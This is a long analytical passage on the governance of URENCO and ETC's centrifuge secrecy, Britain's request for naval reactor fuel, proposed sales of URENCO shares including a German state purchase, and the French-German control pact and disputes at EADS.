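A country that hosts one of these plants gets working centrifuges without learning how to make them. The plant's operator runs ETC's machines as "black boxes", in Hibbs and Rengifo's phrase. The operator knows what goes in and what comes out, but has no access to the technology inside.

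The rule applies to ETC's owners too. Areva bought half of the company but may not see its most valuable secrets, and URENCO has been in much the same position since it handed its know-how to ETC. Under the Cardiff treaty, classified information includes anything someone could learn from the equipment itself, so taking a centrifuge apart without permission would count as obtaining secrets. The treaty also requires the governments to help pass to ETC any centrifuge technology that a plant generates.

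A few people need access to some of the technology. Nuclear regulators have to know something about the centrifuges to judge whether a plant is safe, and someone has to assemble the machines on site. In the United States, ETC shared some design information with a small number of people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and at URENCO's American subsidiary, under formal agreements. A security working group at ETC reports to the Quadripartite Committee.

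The black box hides the centrifuge's design but does not control how the operator uses the machine. An operator who does not understand how the rotors work can still enrich uranium further than the plant's owners intended, so the host country needs inspectors. The host's police could also open a machine, since the plant is on its soil. To prevent this, the partners rely on the host's treaty promise and perhaps on its continuing need for spare parts and new machines.

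### Two rivals with one supplier

URENCO and Orano, formerly Areva, compete for the same customers. Joint ownership of ETC could have ended that competition. One owner might have used its votes to deny the other new centrifuges, or learned about the other's expansion plans from its orders.

The Cardiff treaty protects each parent's access to centrifuges. Nothing in it may hinder ETC from supplying as many as a parent certifies that it needs, and the governments must ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries. According to Urenco, when the European Commission cleared the joint venture, it required commitments that no commercially sensitive information about enrichment would pass between the parents through ETC. Hibbs and Rengifo add that the parents may not give ETC's managers commercial data.

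ETC's managers still have to know how many centrifuges each parent orders, and those orders are a good indication of the parent's future capacity. The competition rules therefore depend on ETC's staff keeping each parent's orders secret from the other. The security rules also depend on the staff, who must keep centrifuge designs secret from both parents.

### Fuel for British submarines

In November 2026, newspapers reported that URENCO's founding agreement gives Britain a special right to use the company's products for military purposes. *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026) attributes the claim to the German business daily Handelsblatt. The right reportedly covers fuel for nuclear-powered submarines but not weapons.

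Britain wants such fuel for its submarine reactors, which run on weapons-grade uranium. It last produced this uranium in 1962, in an older plant at Capenhurst, and has since depended on the United States, which stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1992. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024) announced that Britain was exploring how to produce reactor fuel for defence again. URENCO disclosed on 29 June 2026 that the British government had formally asked for its support. It later confirmed to the newspaper taz that the request concerned the Capenhurst site (Wyputta, *Deutscher Urananreicherer*, 2026).

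Article VI of the Almelo treaty does not forbid URENCO from making submarine fuel for Britain, because a naval reactor is not a nuclear explosive. No article grants Britain a right to that fuel, although the press reports said it had one. Article VI treats Britain differently from its partners only on weapons, so its wording would not prevent URENCO from making submarine fuel for Germany or the Netherlands either.

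A stronger British claim has some official support. The Dutch foreign minister wrote in a letter to parliament dated 29 June (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2026) that when URENCO was founded, Britain had "reserved for itself the possibility of using Urenco's technology for national defence purposes". The translation is from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), which notes that it is unclear whether anyone documented the reservation at the time. The minister wrote about URENCO's technology, whereas the newspapers wrote about its products.

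URENCO's products alone would not be enough, because Stenlund puts the company's enrichment limit at 19.75 percent uranium-235, far below weapons grade. But enriching uranium to that level takes about 92 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, by the same calculation that gave three quarters for ordinary reactor fuel. A small military plant could do the rest. However, the Ministry of Defence has promised to keep civil and defence materials separate, which suggests that it does not plan to take uranium from URENCO's civil stock.

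The International Panel on Fissile Materials finds that the treaty permits enriching the fuel in URENCO's own plant at Capenhurst, and that Britain could withdraw the military material from IAEA safeguards. But it doubts that the other owners would agree, because the governments founded URENCO for commercial enrichment.

The panel therefore expects a separate British military plant that uses ETC centrifuges. The Almelo treaty bars the partners only from *commercial* enrichment outside the joint venture, and neither the Joint Committee nor the Quadripartite Committee has an explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a partner. France provides a partial precedent, since a plant there uses ETC centrifuges to supply low-enriched uranium for naval reactors.

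But the panel goes too far in concluding that the Almelo treaty alone would not restrict Britain's military use of the shared information. Under Article IV, a government may use information it receives through the treaty only for the purposes of the collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". The Cardiff treaty has a similar clause. Britain could reply that the collaboration's purpose is enrichment in general, or that it is buying machines rather than using information. If neither argument held, Britain would need an agreement, and the reservation that the Dutch minister described might count as one.

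The other governments may also be able to block the plant through ETC's owners. The panel notes that the Treaty of Cardiff guarantees supply only to URENCO and Orano, so these governments could have their representatives vote against selling centrifuges to the British military. This would be harder for Germany than for the Netherlands or France while RWE and E.ON hold the German shares. Britain could invoke the rule against discriminating between plants in the four countries, which does not mention whether a plant is civil or military.

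The Dutch government has shown no wish to block the project. The minister wrote that URENCO was "obliged to cooperate" and that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. An accompanying memo stated that the request was compatible with the Almelo treaty but withheld further details. Germany had made no public statement by July 2026.

In 1995 Britain voluntarily promised not to produce uranium for weapons. Its submarines use uranium of the same grade, so the International Panel on Fissile Materials argues that if Britain produced more for them, it would have to find a way to prove that none of it went into warheads. Inspections under Article VII would not prove this, because they would not cover a separate military plant.

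## Selling a share of URENCO

E.ON and RWE had wanted to sell their third of URENCO for more than twenty years, and Britain's request for help with submarine fuel reportedly gave them a new reason. The British, Dutch and German governments all have to accept the buyer, so an owner cannot simply take the highest bid. Hibbs and Rengifo write that shares changed hands at times between 1971 and 2013 but always stayed with state-owned or commercial bodies incorporated in the three countries.

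### The steps of a sale

The sale of one national third would go roughly as follows:

1. The owner decides whether to sell its URENCO shares or the holding company that owns them. In 2013, Hibbs and Rengifo expected the sellers to offer shares in the holding companies.
2. The owner settles with the other shareholders whatever their private agreements require.
3. The Joint Committee votes on the change of ownership, and all three governments have to agree.
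4. The buyer obtains any other official approvals. Since 2022, for example, anyone whose stake in a British civil nuclear company rises above 25 percent has needed clearance under Britain's national security law.
5. The new owner gains influence over who sits on URENCO's board.

The second step is the hardest to describe, because the shareholder agreements are private. Owners of joint companies often give each other a right of pre-emption, which lets them buy a departing partner's shares before an outsider can. Many also agree that if one owner finds a buyer, the others may sell to that buyer on the same terms. URENCO's owners may have agreed to one, both or neither of these terms. A pre-emption right would be hard to reconcile with the treaty, because if Britain bought the German third, it would own two thirds of the company and Germany would have to give up its claim to an equal interest.

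It is unclear whether the committee would have to vote if an investor bought the holding company through which the British government owns its URENCO shares. The treaty covers changes in the joint firms' membership, and in English law a company's members are the shareholders on its register. URENCO's register would still show the holding company's name after the sale, so a seller could argue that the membership had not changed and that no vote was necessary. Hibbs and Rengifo assume that the committee would have to approve such a sale too, and the governments negotiated in 2013 as if its approval were required.

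The approval process is the same whether the buyer comes from inside or outside the three countries. A government also votes on the sale of its own shares, so the British and Dutch governments had votes on the 2013 sale even though they were the sellers.

### Three sellers in 2013

All three one-third stakes in URENCO came up for sale in 2013. The British government was selling public assets to reduce the national debt. In April it announced that it was going ahead with plans to sell some or all of its stake, and that Germany and the Netherlands had agreed. It would sell only if the deal protected Britain's security and non-proliferation interests and gave taxpayers value for money.

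E.ON and RWE wanted to sell mainly for reasons of business strategy, and Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power made them more determined. In January 2013 the German economics ministry told members of parliament that it would accept new owners only if the sale prevented proliferation, protected the centrifuge technology and left URENCO economically viable.

The Netherlands was the most reluctant to sell. In 2012 it still wanted to keep the existing owners on security grounds, and Hibbs and Rengifo connect its caution with the memory of Khan's theft. In May 2013 it agreed to sell. Dutch officials expected the three one-third stakes to fetch more if sold together, because the buyer would then control the company. The government may also have wanted to avoid being left as a minority owner beside a new majority owner if the others sold to a single buyer.

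Some estimates put URENCO's market value at around 15 billion dollars, or about 5 billion for each third. Press reports named possible buyers from Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, among other countries. A sale to France's Areva would have joined two competitors that the European Commission had taken care to keep apart. South Korea was pressing the United States at the time for permission to enrich uranium, so a Korean owner might have wanted a plant at home. Hibbs and Rengifo thought a new owner was unlikely to get one, because all three governments would have had to agree.

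### The Dutch conditions

When the Dutch government agreed to sell, it wanted the three treaty governments to keep certain rights that would override those of the new shareholders. Hibbs and Rengifo list these rights. Some of them repeated what the Treaty of Almelo already provided, and others went much further:

| Right the Dutch wanted for the governments | What the treaty already provided |
|---|---|
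| Supervise URENCO's compliance with the treaty | The Joint Committee does this |
| Approve shareholders, the size of their stakes and later sales | The committee decides on changes of ownership |
| Approve changes in the company's structure | The committee decides on changes to the founding documents |
| Oversee new enrichment contracts and the disposal of radioactive waste | The committee decides on exports from the three countries, but has no general power over contracts or waste |
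| Oversee the hiring of directors, and dismiss any who create proliferation, safety or supply risks | Nothing comparable |
| Take away a shareholder's voting rights | Nothing comparable |

The Dutch had good reason to ask again for powers that the governments already had. The treaty gives the governments no direct claim against a Canadian or Japanese investor, but the same rules would bind that investor if they were written into URENCO's articles. The articles could also cover sales of the holding companies, which would settle the question about membership.

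Interested buyers and officials representing the other shareholders told the Dutch that no new owner would find these terms attractive. The Dutch government hoped to get a higher price by selling control of the company, but it also wanted governments to be able to oversee contracts, dismiss directors and suspend votes, so a buyer would have paid extra for only partial control.

Hibbs and Rengifo suggested a new agreement among the three governments that would spell out their responsibilities and treaty rights in more detail and leave routine business to the shareholders. They did not expect new owners to endanger the centrifuge secrets, and pointed out that the German utilities had never challenged the governments' authority over them. But they accepted that private owners from other countries might press the Joint Committee to relax its oversight of some operations.

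In October 2013 the governments were still negotiating and hoped for an agreement in November, but no sale followed. The most likely reason is the dispute over the Dutch conditions, because any one government could hold up the whole deal. Falling enrichment prices probably made a sale harder. The spot price fell by more than half in the five years after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, as Japan shut down its reactors, and this must have reduced what buyers would offer. Both explanations are inferences from the circumstances.

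### Germany as the buyer

URENCO's business had recovered by 2026. World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026) reports that the company had a record order book. Agerpres' *Statul german este interesat de participațiile deținute de RWE și E.ON* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that orders stood at more than 18 billion euros in 2025 and that only Russia's Rosatom supplied more enrichment. Many Western utilities were looking to replace Russian supplies.

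*Die Welt*, citing insiders, reported on 12 November 2026 that the German government was willing to pay 4 billion euros for the utilities' one-third stake in URENCO, according to Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026). A corresponding item appeared the same day in the budget committee's final session on the 2027 budget, according to a dpa-AFX report on BÖRSE ONLINE.

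The budget item is official, but it does not mention URENCO. Only unnamed sources have linked the two. *Die Welt* cited insiders, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* cited sources in the governing coalition, and sources in the Bundestag confirmed the plan to dpa. The two ministries involved and both utilities declined to comment, and a URENCO spokesman said the company does not comment on its ownership. The plan is credible because several newsrooms obtained the same account, although their sources may all belong to the same small circle in Berlin.

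The evidence for the government's motives is weaker. Stenlund relays a report in *Handelsblatt*, based on government sources, that Britain had asked Germany to help keep URENCO under European control. The same sources described American interest in buying into the company and said that the German government had quickly agreed to take the shares to prevent an American takeover. Stenlund names no American buyer and mentions no offer. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s coalition sources supported part of this story, saying that other European states also wanted Germany to invest.

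American interest in buying a share would be plausible, because URENCO owns the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States. World Nuclear News' *Urenco breaks ground for new enrichment capacity* (2026) reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, attended the ceremony for the plant's expansion in August 2026, but his attendance is not evidence of an American bid.

Insiders told *Die Welt* that the utilities wanted to sell because a fuel company had no strategic value for them after Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and because URENCO was doing more and more military work at Britain's request. Investors seem to have liked the idea. *taz* reported that E.ON's shares rose by 1.5 percent on 13 November and RWE's by 0.3 percent.

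German politicians disagreed about the purchase. Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democrat specialising in foreign and defence policy, welcomed it, according to *Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes* (2026). Mona Neubaur, the Green economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, was "stunned", as Wyputta reported in *Atomare Rüstung* (2026). She also heads the nuclear regulator in that state, where the Gronau plant is located. She objected to spending so much money and to supporting URENCO's move from energy towards military uses.

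The Bundestag passed the 2027 budget on 27 November, with total spending of 556 billion euros, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag beschließt Haushalt für 2027* (2026). The 4 billion euros probably survived, since the full parliament normally adopts the version its budget committee approved. The money does not seem to be in the economics ministry's core budget, which the committee had set at 5.65 billion euros, only 96.3 million more than the government's draft, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026). A budget item only allows the government to spend the money, and by early December neither the government nor the utilities had announced a deal.

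### Why pay when a veto is free?

If *Handelsblatt*'s sources are right about the motive, the German government is preparing to pay 4 billion euros to prevent a sale that it could block in the Joint Committee without paying anything.

One possible explanation is diplomatic. A veto would mean openly rejecting an investor from an allied country where URENCO is expanding. If the German government buys the shares first, nobody has to vote against the American investor.

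A veto would also keep E.ON and RWE as owners when URENCO needs investment to fill its orders. Shareholders who want to leave a company have little reason to put more money into it, as the Dutch state found with its industrial partners after 1976.

The consent rules also make a treaty government the natural buyer. Suppose the German third is worth 4 billion euros to the utilities as a source of dividends. An outsider who could appoint directors and resell freely might offer 4.5 billion, and the utilities would sell. If the governments reserve the rights that the Dutch wanted in 2013, the outsider might offer only 3.5 billion, and the utilities would keep their shares even though they would rather leave. The German government could still pay 4 billion or more. The reserved rights would deter it less because it would help exercise them, and it may also value keeping the shares out of foreign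 hands.

A government in this position could abuse its power by vetoing every other buyer and then offering the utilities a low price. The utilities' main protection is that they can refuse to sell and keep collecting dividends. The reported figure does not look like the price of a forced sale. At the exchange rate of October 2013, a third of 15 billion dollars was about 3.7 billion euros. The 4 billion euros in the budget is slightly more, although it is worth less after thirteen years of inflation and may have to cover costs besides the purchase price.

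The purchase would not require a new treaty, because the Treaty of Almelo entitles the German government itself to an equal interest. The purchase would still need the committee's consent, which Britain is unlikely to refuse if it asked for the purchase. A later German government that wanted to sell the shares would face the same rules as E.ON and RWE.

Britain might also find the German state a less convenient co-owner than the old ones, because owning shares would make it easier for Germany to use URENCO's half of ETC to obstruct the supply of centrifuges for British submarine fuel.

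## The French-German control pact at EADS, 2000 to 2012

The French and Spanish states held EADS shares through state companies, while the carmaker Daimler represented the German side. These shareholders controlled EADS through the Participation Agreement, which they signed when the merger took effect in July 2000. Germany had no treaty veto at EADS like the one it has at URENCO.

The founders wanted to prevent either France or Germany from dominating the company. "With an imbalance, we would not have succeeded," the chairman of EADS, Bodo Uebber, told FlightGlobal ten years later. Uebber also sat on Daimler's management board, so he had an interest in defending the arrangement.

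### Who owned the shares and who voted them

The merging companies had signed the founding agreements in October and December 1999, according to Lagardère's *Aerospatiale Matra / EADS* (2000). Lagardère was a French media group that had merged its defence business into the state's aircraft maker, Aerospatiale. In its registration document for investors, EADS (2010) set out the chain of ownership at the end of that year:

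- France: The state owned Sogepa, and Lagardère owned a company called Désirade. Sogepa held two thirds and Désirade one third of a partnership called Sogeade, which owned the French side's EADS shares.
- Germany: Daimler's aerospace holding company held two thirds of DASA AG, which owned the German side's EADS shares. A group of investors held the other third, but Daimler controlled the votes.
- Spain: The state owned SEPI, which held the Spanish shares.

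Sogeade, DASA and SEPI pledged their shares to a Dutch company, EADS Participations B.V. They remained the owners, but only EADS Participations could vote the shares. According to FlightGlobal, the founders chose the Netherlands because it was neutral territory.

The percentages of EADS's capital in the pool changed as follows, using FlightGlobal's figures for the early years and those that EADS (2012) gave its shareholders for the end of 2011:

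| Side | Early years | Start of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| France (Sogeade) | About 30 | 22.35 |
| Germany (DASA) | About 30 | 22.35 |
| Spain (SEPI) | 5.5 | 5.45 |
| Whole pool | Just over 65 | 50.14 |

The pool shrank because Daimler and Lagardère each gave up 7.5 percent of EADS from 2006. They announced their plans on the same day, which kept the two sides equal. The French state kept its 15 percent, the most it could normally hold under a separate agreement with Daimler.

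At the start of 2012, the pool had 50.36 percent of the votes, only about 3 million more than half. It had more power than this share suggests, because many small shareholders don't vote. If the public had used half of its votes at a meeting, the pool would have had 67 percent of the votes cast, just enough for the two-thirds majority needed to change the company's articles.

### Parity in the boardroom

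France and Germany had equal power in EADS Participations, and Spain had much less. At first the French and German sides each had four directors on the board and Spain had one. From October 2007 there were seven directors: two from Sogeade, two from Daimler, one from SEPI, and a chairman and chief executive whom the French and German directors chose together. Every decision needed at least four votes, including those of all four Sogeade and Daimler directors. Those four could therefore pass any decision without the other directors. Any one of them could also block a decision, but Spain's director could not.

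The same seven people sat on the board of EADS itself, along with four independent directors. Ordinary decisions needed six of the eleven votes. If one side had fewer directors at a meeting, one of its directors could cast as many votes as the other side's directors combined. At least one director from each side had to attend, so either side could in principle have stopped a meeting by staying away.

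The most important decisions at EADS needed a Qualified Majority, which had to include both Sogeade directors and both Daimler directors. Investments, projects and sales worth more than 350 million euros had to go to the board, and those worth more than 500 million needed the Qualified Majority.

Parity also applied to the top jobs. Until 22 October 2007, EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each pair. After repeated quarrels between the two sides, the company switched to a single chairman and chief executive, with one person in each post. Daimler and Sogeade also gave up two board seats each to make room for the independent directors.

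The new rules still assigned the top jobs by nationality. One of the chairman and chief executive had to be German and the other French. The head of Airbus, then EADS's airliner division, had to have the chairman's nationality, and the division's chief operating officer had to have the chief executive's. In March 2011 the chairman, Uebber, was German and the chief executive, Louis Gallois, was French, so a German had to run Airbus. If the two sides could not agree on a new chairman, an interim chairman could serve for up to two months but had to have the same citizenship as the previous one.

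The board could remove a chairman or chief executive over one side's objections in only one way. After three years, any director could ask the board whether that person had missed major targets or failed to carry out the board's strategy, and a simple majority could then withdraw confidence. But the French and German directors still had to agree on the replacement.

### What each owner could block

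The French state had to exercise its rights through Sogeade, which it owned jointly with Lagardère. The state's holding company, Sogepa, and Lagardère each nominated four of the eight directors of the company that managed Sogeade, even though the state owned twice as much of Sogeade as Lagardère did. Certain matters required the agreement of six directors. If the state's nominees prevented this, Sogeade's directors at EADS Participations had to vote against the proposal, which blocked it.

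On other matters the eight directors met in advance and voted, but the result did not bind Sogeade's directors at EADS. This produced an odd division of powers:

| Decision | French state | Daimler | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or selling a business for more than €500 million | Veto | Veto | No veto |
| Strategic alliances and cooperation agreements | Veto | Veto | No veto |
| Launching a product that costs more than €500 million | Opinion only | Veto | No veto |
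| Appointing the chairman, the chief executive or the head of Airbus | Opinion only | Veto | No veto |
| Proposing a change to the articles | Opinion only | Veto | No veto |
| Selling the ballistic missile business | Veto | Veto | No veto |
| Projects costing €350–500 million | No veto | No veto | No veto |

Formally, the French state could stop EADS from buying another company but not from launching a new airliner. Lagardère, a media group, could stop both, because its executives held both of Sogeade's seats on the EADS board in 2011. Lagardère therefore held France's formal veto over new aircraft and senior appointments. The French government surely had informal influence over those executives, since it was Lagardère's partner in Sogeade.

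The French state could veto large acquisitions and alliances by EADS. Its veto passed through two holding companies, but the contracts obliged Sogeade's directors to carry it out. FlightGlobal therefore understated the French state's position when it reported, in the company's early years, that the governments had no direct influence over EADS apart from French rights over missiles.

### A purchase from proposal to vote

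In 2011 Astrium, EADS's space division, agreed to buy the satellite communications company Vizada. EADS put the price at 673 million euros, to be paid from its existing cash. A purchase of this size had to pass through these stages under the pact:

1. Management proposes the purchase. It cannot go ahead alone, because the price is above 350 million euros.
2. The eight directors of Sogeade's manager vote. Because the price is also above 500 million, six must agree, so the French state can stop the purchase here.
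3. The EADS board votes. Six of its eleven members must agree, including both Daimler directors and both Sogeade directors. Daimler can stop the purchase here, and so can Lagardère if its executives hold the Sogeade seats.
4. If the board is deadlocked, the matter normally goes to Arnaud Lagardère, the head of the Lagardère group, and the chief executive of Daimler. They can keep looking for a compromise, but neither can overrule the other.

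The board could normally approve a cash purchase like Vizada without a shareholder vote. If EADS had wanted to pay with new shares, it would also have needed its shareholders' approval. At an illustrative price of 20 euros a share, it would have had to issue about 34 million shares. The authority the board requested in 2012, for example, covered only 4.5 million.

At the shareholders' meeting, EADS Participations would have voted its majority as a single block. It could have voted in favour only if both the French and German directors agreed. The French state would have had a second veto, because EADS needed its consent to issue new shares worth more than 500 million euros without giving existing shareholders the right to buy them first.

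The pact contained an unusual way to break a deadlock. If shareholders had the power to decide the matter, it could go to a general meeting where the votes of Sogeade, Daimler and SEPI did not count, which left the decision to the public shareholders. However, if the French state had caused the deadlock by using its veto, both Sogepa and Daimler had to agree to the meeting. The state could therefore, through Sogepa, stop the public shareholders from overriding its veto.

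Using the veto could still be expensive for the French state. If the state blocked a large acquisition and deadlock followed, Daimler could require Sogeade to buy all its EADS shares at an average market price. DASA held about 183 million shares at the end of 2010, which would have cost 3.7 billion euros at 20 euros each. Lagardère could insist that Sogepa buy them instead of Sogeade, so the state would pay the full price.

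This option protected Daimler's investment but did little for Germany's influence. If Daimler had used it, the German side's shares would have gone to the French side and the partners would have had to dissolve the pool. The threat probably made the French state more careful with its veto, but using the option would have ended the parity the pact was meant to preserve.

### French rights over nuclear missiles

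The rocket business that Aerospatiale Matra brought into the merger was also responsible for France's strategic nuclear missiles. Satellite Today's *Astrium Merger Approved by EC* (2000) reported that France might have to move the missile work into a separate state-owned company before EADS could be formed. Instead, the missile business went into EADS, and the French state obtained special rights over it through a contract with the company, the Ballistic Missiles Agreement.

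This agreement gave the state a veto, and then an option to buy the missile business, if an outsider acquired more than 10 percent of EADS's shares or votes. These rights arose again each time an outsider's holding passed another multiple of 10 percent. Companies affiliated with Daimler or Lagardère did not count as outsiders. The state could also oppose any sale of the missile business, and it would keep a veto and a purchase option if its agreement with Lagardère ended.

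France had a further safeguard inside Sogeade that worked much like a golden share. Even if Sogepa's holding there fell to a single share, it could nominate a director whose approval was needed to sell the business that designed and integrated the missiles. The director's approval was also needed to sell EADS's controlling stakes in several specialist suppliers, including Sodern and Nuclétudes.

Daimler could sell its shares to Sogeade if the French state vetoed an ordinary acquisition, but not if it vetoed a decision about missiles. The state could therefore protect the missiles without risking a bill for billions of euros. However, material decisions about the missiles also needed the Qualified Majority, so Daimler's directors could block a decision about part of France's nuclear deterrent.

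EADS's summary of the founding agreements listed no matching German right over sensitive German factories. Germany had to rely on Daimler's general veto, which would disappear if Daimler left.

### Keeping outsiders out and the sides equal

The pact also limited how its members could sell their pooled shares. If Daimler wanted to sell some, Sogeade could buy them or sell shares of its own in proportion. Daimler had the same choice if Sogeade wanted to sell, and both had it if Spain did. These rules let an owner reduce its holding without automatically making the other side dominant.

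The pact's terms also allowed both sides to reduce their holdings together. The partners had to dissolve the pool if either side fell below 10 percent of EADS, but if the gap between them was 5 percentage points or less, the pool could continue until one of them fell to 5 percent. If one side held 9 percent, for example, the pool could continue if the other also held 9 percent, but not if it held 22 percent.

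If a rival company took over Daimler, Sogeade could require Daimler to try to sell its EADS shares, and Sogeade would have the first right to buy them at the price a third party had offered. The same principle applied to the French side. Without this rule, a buyer could have gained half the control of EADS by buying one of its owners.

The members also promised to resist unwelcome investors in EADS itself. If Daimler or Sogeade objected to a shareholder whose stake had reached the equivalent of 12.5 percent of the pooled shares, the members had to use all their influence to stop it from gaining more power. With the pool at half of EADS, the threshold was about 6.3 percent of the company. In September 2006 the Russian bank Vneshtorgbank disclosed a holding of 5.04 percent, which was too small to trigger either this promise or France's missile rights.

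### From Daimler to the German state bank

Germany relied on Daimler because the German federal government had no shares to contribute when the French and German aerospace industries merged. Daimler-Benz had bought up German aerospace companies from 1985 onwards and combined them in DASA. The French state did have shares to contribute, having merged six state-owned companies into one and later brought in Lagardère as a private partner. The city of Hamburg owned 6.15 percent of Daimler's aerospace holding company, but FlightGlobal reported that Daimler had agreed to buy this stake for 450 million euros in 2007.

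A private representative also suited an arrangement that tried to limit state ownership. The French state had promised Daimler not to own more than 15 percent, and holding France to that promise would have been harder if the German government had wanted shares of its own.

The German government had a weak formal position because it relied on Daimler. In July 2007, Daimler, Lagardère and the French government, as owners, decided with EADS's managers to abolish the company's dual leadership. EADS said the German government "was also consulted".

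The larger problem was that Daimler wanted to reduce its investment in aircraft. In February 2007 it transferred about 7.5 percent of EADS, a third of its remaining economic interest, to Dedalus, a consortium of private and public investors. Daimler kept the votes on the full 22.5 percent, which preserved parity with France. If the partners had dissolved this structure and Daimler had paid the investors in EADS shares, the German state and the French side would both have had rights to buy those shares to maintain the balance.

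The state bank KfW held 13 percent of Dedalus, equal to 0.97 percent of EADS. German public money was therefore at risk before 2012, but Daimler kept the voting rights.

In November 2011 Daimler announced an understanding with the federal government that KfW would buy another 7.5 percent of EADS from Daimler, and that the two would pool their votes in a holding company. In the final transaction, in December 2012, Daimler instead sold 7.44 percent on the market, and KfW bought only a little over a third of those shares. KfW also bought out the private investors and the state of Baden-Württemberg in the Dedalus consortium. Hamburg, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Bavaria kept their shares in it.

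KfW (2013) said that the German government had instructed it to buy EADS shares to preserve the balance between German and French ownership. The government took on all the risks and any gains. It could now pursue its interests in EADS by instructing KfW, without first having to persuade Daimler. It also had to bear losses that had previously fallen on Daimler and other investors.

Investors outside the pact bought the rest of the shares Daimler sold, about 4.7 percent of EADS, so the pool's share of the votes fell from just over half to roughly 45 percent. KfW joined the old pact while the owners waited for a shareholders' meeting in March 2013 to vote on a new one.

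## Disputes between France and Germany over EADS

The pact allowed the French and German sides of EADS to veto each other's proposals. Between 2004 and 2012 the two countries clashed over the top jobs, the A380 airliner, a plan to cut 10,000 posts and a merger with BAE Systems. Equal power between the two sides caused some of the damage, but any large aircraft maker might have suffered the rest.

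### The fight over the top jobs

The first two chief executives, Philippe Camus and Rainer Hertrich, worked together fairly smoothly for more than four years. Late in 2004, the French press reported that the French government wanted to replace Camus with Noël Forgeard, the head of Airbus. FlightGlobal described rumours of a bigger plan to merge EADS with the French defence electronics group Thales and make Forgeard sole chief executive. Camus called the campaign "pitiful" but agreed to leave to prevent a power struggle. Hertrich, who was also leaving, complained in a German newspaper of "personal ambition" on the French side.

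Both sides cared about these jobs because Airbus earned nearly four fifths of EADS's profits in 2004. The Thales plan also threatened the balance between French and German shareholdings in EADS. The French public sector still owned 31 percent of Thales in 2006, according to *Les faiblesses de l'État actionnaire d'entreprises industrielles de défense* (2013), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court. If EADS had paid for Thales in shares, French shareholders would have held more of EADS than German ones. DaimlerChrysler, as Daimler was then called, therefore ruled out a full merger, DW reported.

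The French and German sides could each block the other on the EADS board. By 2007 each side had five directors and Spain had one, and a decision needed seven votes, so neither side could win with only the Spanish director's support. Le Grand and Ries (2007) explain in *Rapport d'information sur la situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution*, a report for the French Senate, that the threshold was meant to stop the Spanish director from deciding between the other two sides.

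DaimlerChrysler would not accept a single French chief executive, so the two sides agreed on two new ones, Forgeard and the German Thomas Enders. They had still not chosen a head of Airbus when the shareholders met in May 2005, as DW's *EADS New Chiefs Leave Airbus Hanging* (2005) reported. They reached a deal on 25 June, according to Space Daily's *EADS Names New Leaders* (2005). Gustav Humbert, a German, became the first non-French head of Airbus, but he reported to Forgeard.

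The French head of the space business also answered to Forgeard, while the German head of defence and the French head of helicopters answered to Enders. The Spanish head of military transport aircraft answered to both. FlightGlobal's *Executive shake-up at EADS and Airbus leaves mercurial Frenchman in control* called this structure "byzantine", but quoted analysts who thought Forgeard's promotion would bring Airbus closer to its parent company.

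The settlement lasted about a year. In July 2006, after EADS had announced a long delay to the A380, Forgeard and Humbert both left. Louis Gallois, the head of the French state railway, replaced Forgeard, and Christian Streiff, from the glassmaker Saint-Gobain, took over Airbus, as DW's *Superjumbo's Delays Spell Bosses' Demise* reported. Streiff resigned on 9 October after three months. Wings, an aviation magazine, attributed his resignation to politics and quoted an executive of the airline Emirates, the A380's largest customer, who complained that political interference had "plagued" the company. Gallois then ran Airbus as well as sharing the top job at EADS, which made him the fourth head of Airbus between June 2005 and October 2006.

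The French state had more influence over the choice of EADS chief executives than its formal right suggested. The contracts entitled it only to give an opinion on the choice, but it could reject the people Lagardère proposed for the French seats on the EADS board, where the chief executives also sat. The Lagardère group told the Cour des comptes that it sometimes proposed candidates it knew the state would accept, to avoid deadlock, and that it had nominated both Forgeard and Gallois at the state's express request.

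The dispute was also partly a quarrel among the French. Arnaud Lagardère, one of the two chairmen of EADS, told the senators in 2007 that Forgeard had lost interest in the A380 because he was busy lobbying ministries for Camus's job. Lagardère had obvious reasons to blame a former subordinate, but Le Grand and Ries accepted much of his account and concluded that rivalry among the French managers was a major cause of the A380's delays.

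### The wiring of the A380

The 555-seat A380 was the first big project of the newly formed EADS. The four countries' factories divided the work much as they had on earlier Airbus aircraft. The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) reported that Forgeard had asked engineers in all four countries to use one design system, Catia 5. But the engineers in Hamburg were still using older software than their colleagues in Toulouse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall*.

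Each A380 contained about 530 kilometres of cable, with 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors. The trouble developed in this order:

1. Designers kept changing the aircraft, and each change could alter the route or length of the wires.
2. The Hamburg engineers had not mastered the software for the three-dimensional digital model and could not update it fast enough.
3. Hamburg sent fuselage sections to Toulouse with wiring that no longer matched the rest of the aircraft.
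4. Workers in Toulouse found the mismatch when they tried to connect the sections.
5. Airbus had to take some aircraft apart and rewire the first 25 or so by hand.

Forgeard told the senators that the teams in Hamburg, Germany, had failed to check their drawings against the general design. He also admitted that managers at Airbus headquarters, where he had been in charge, had then trusted too much in the repairs and misjudged how long they would take.

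The schedule slipped three times in sixteen months. The French civil aviation authority's figures, which Le Grand and Ries reproduce, show how many A380s Airbus expected to deliver each year:

| Schedule | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 20 | 28 | 32 | 29 | 109 |
| June 2005 | 2 | 29 | 39 | 45 | 115 |
| June 2006 | 0 | 13 | 27 | 43 | 83 |
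| October 2006 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 25 | 39 |

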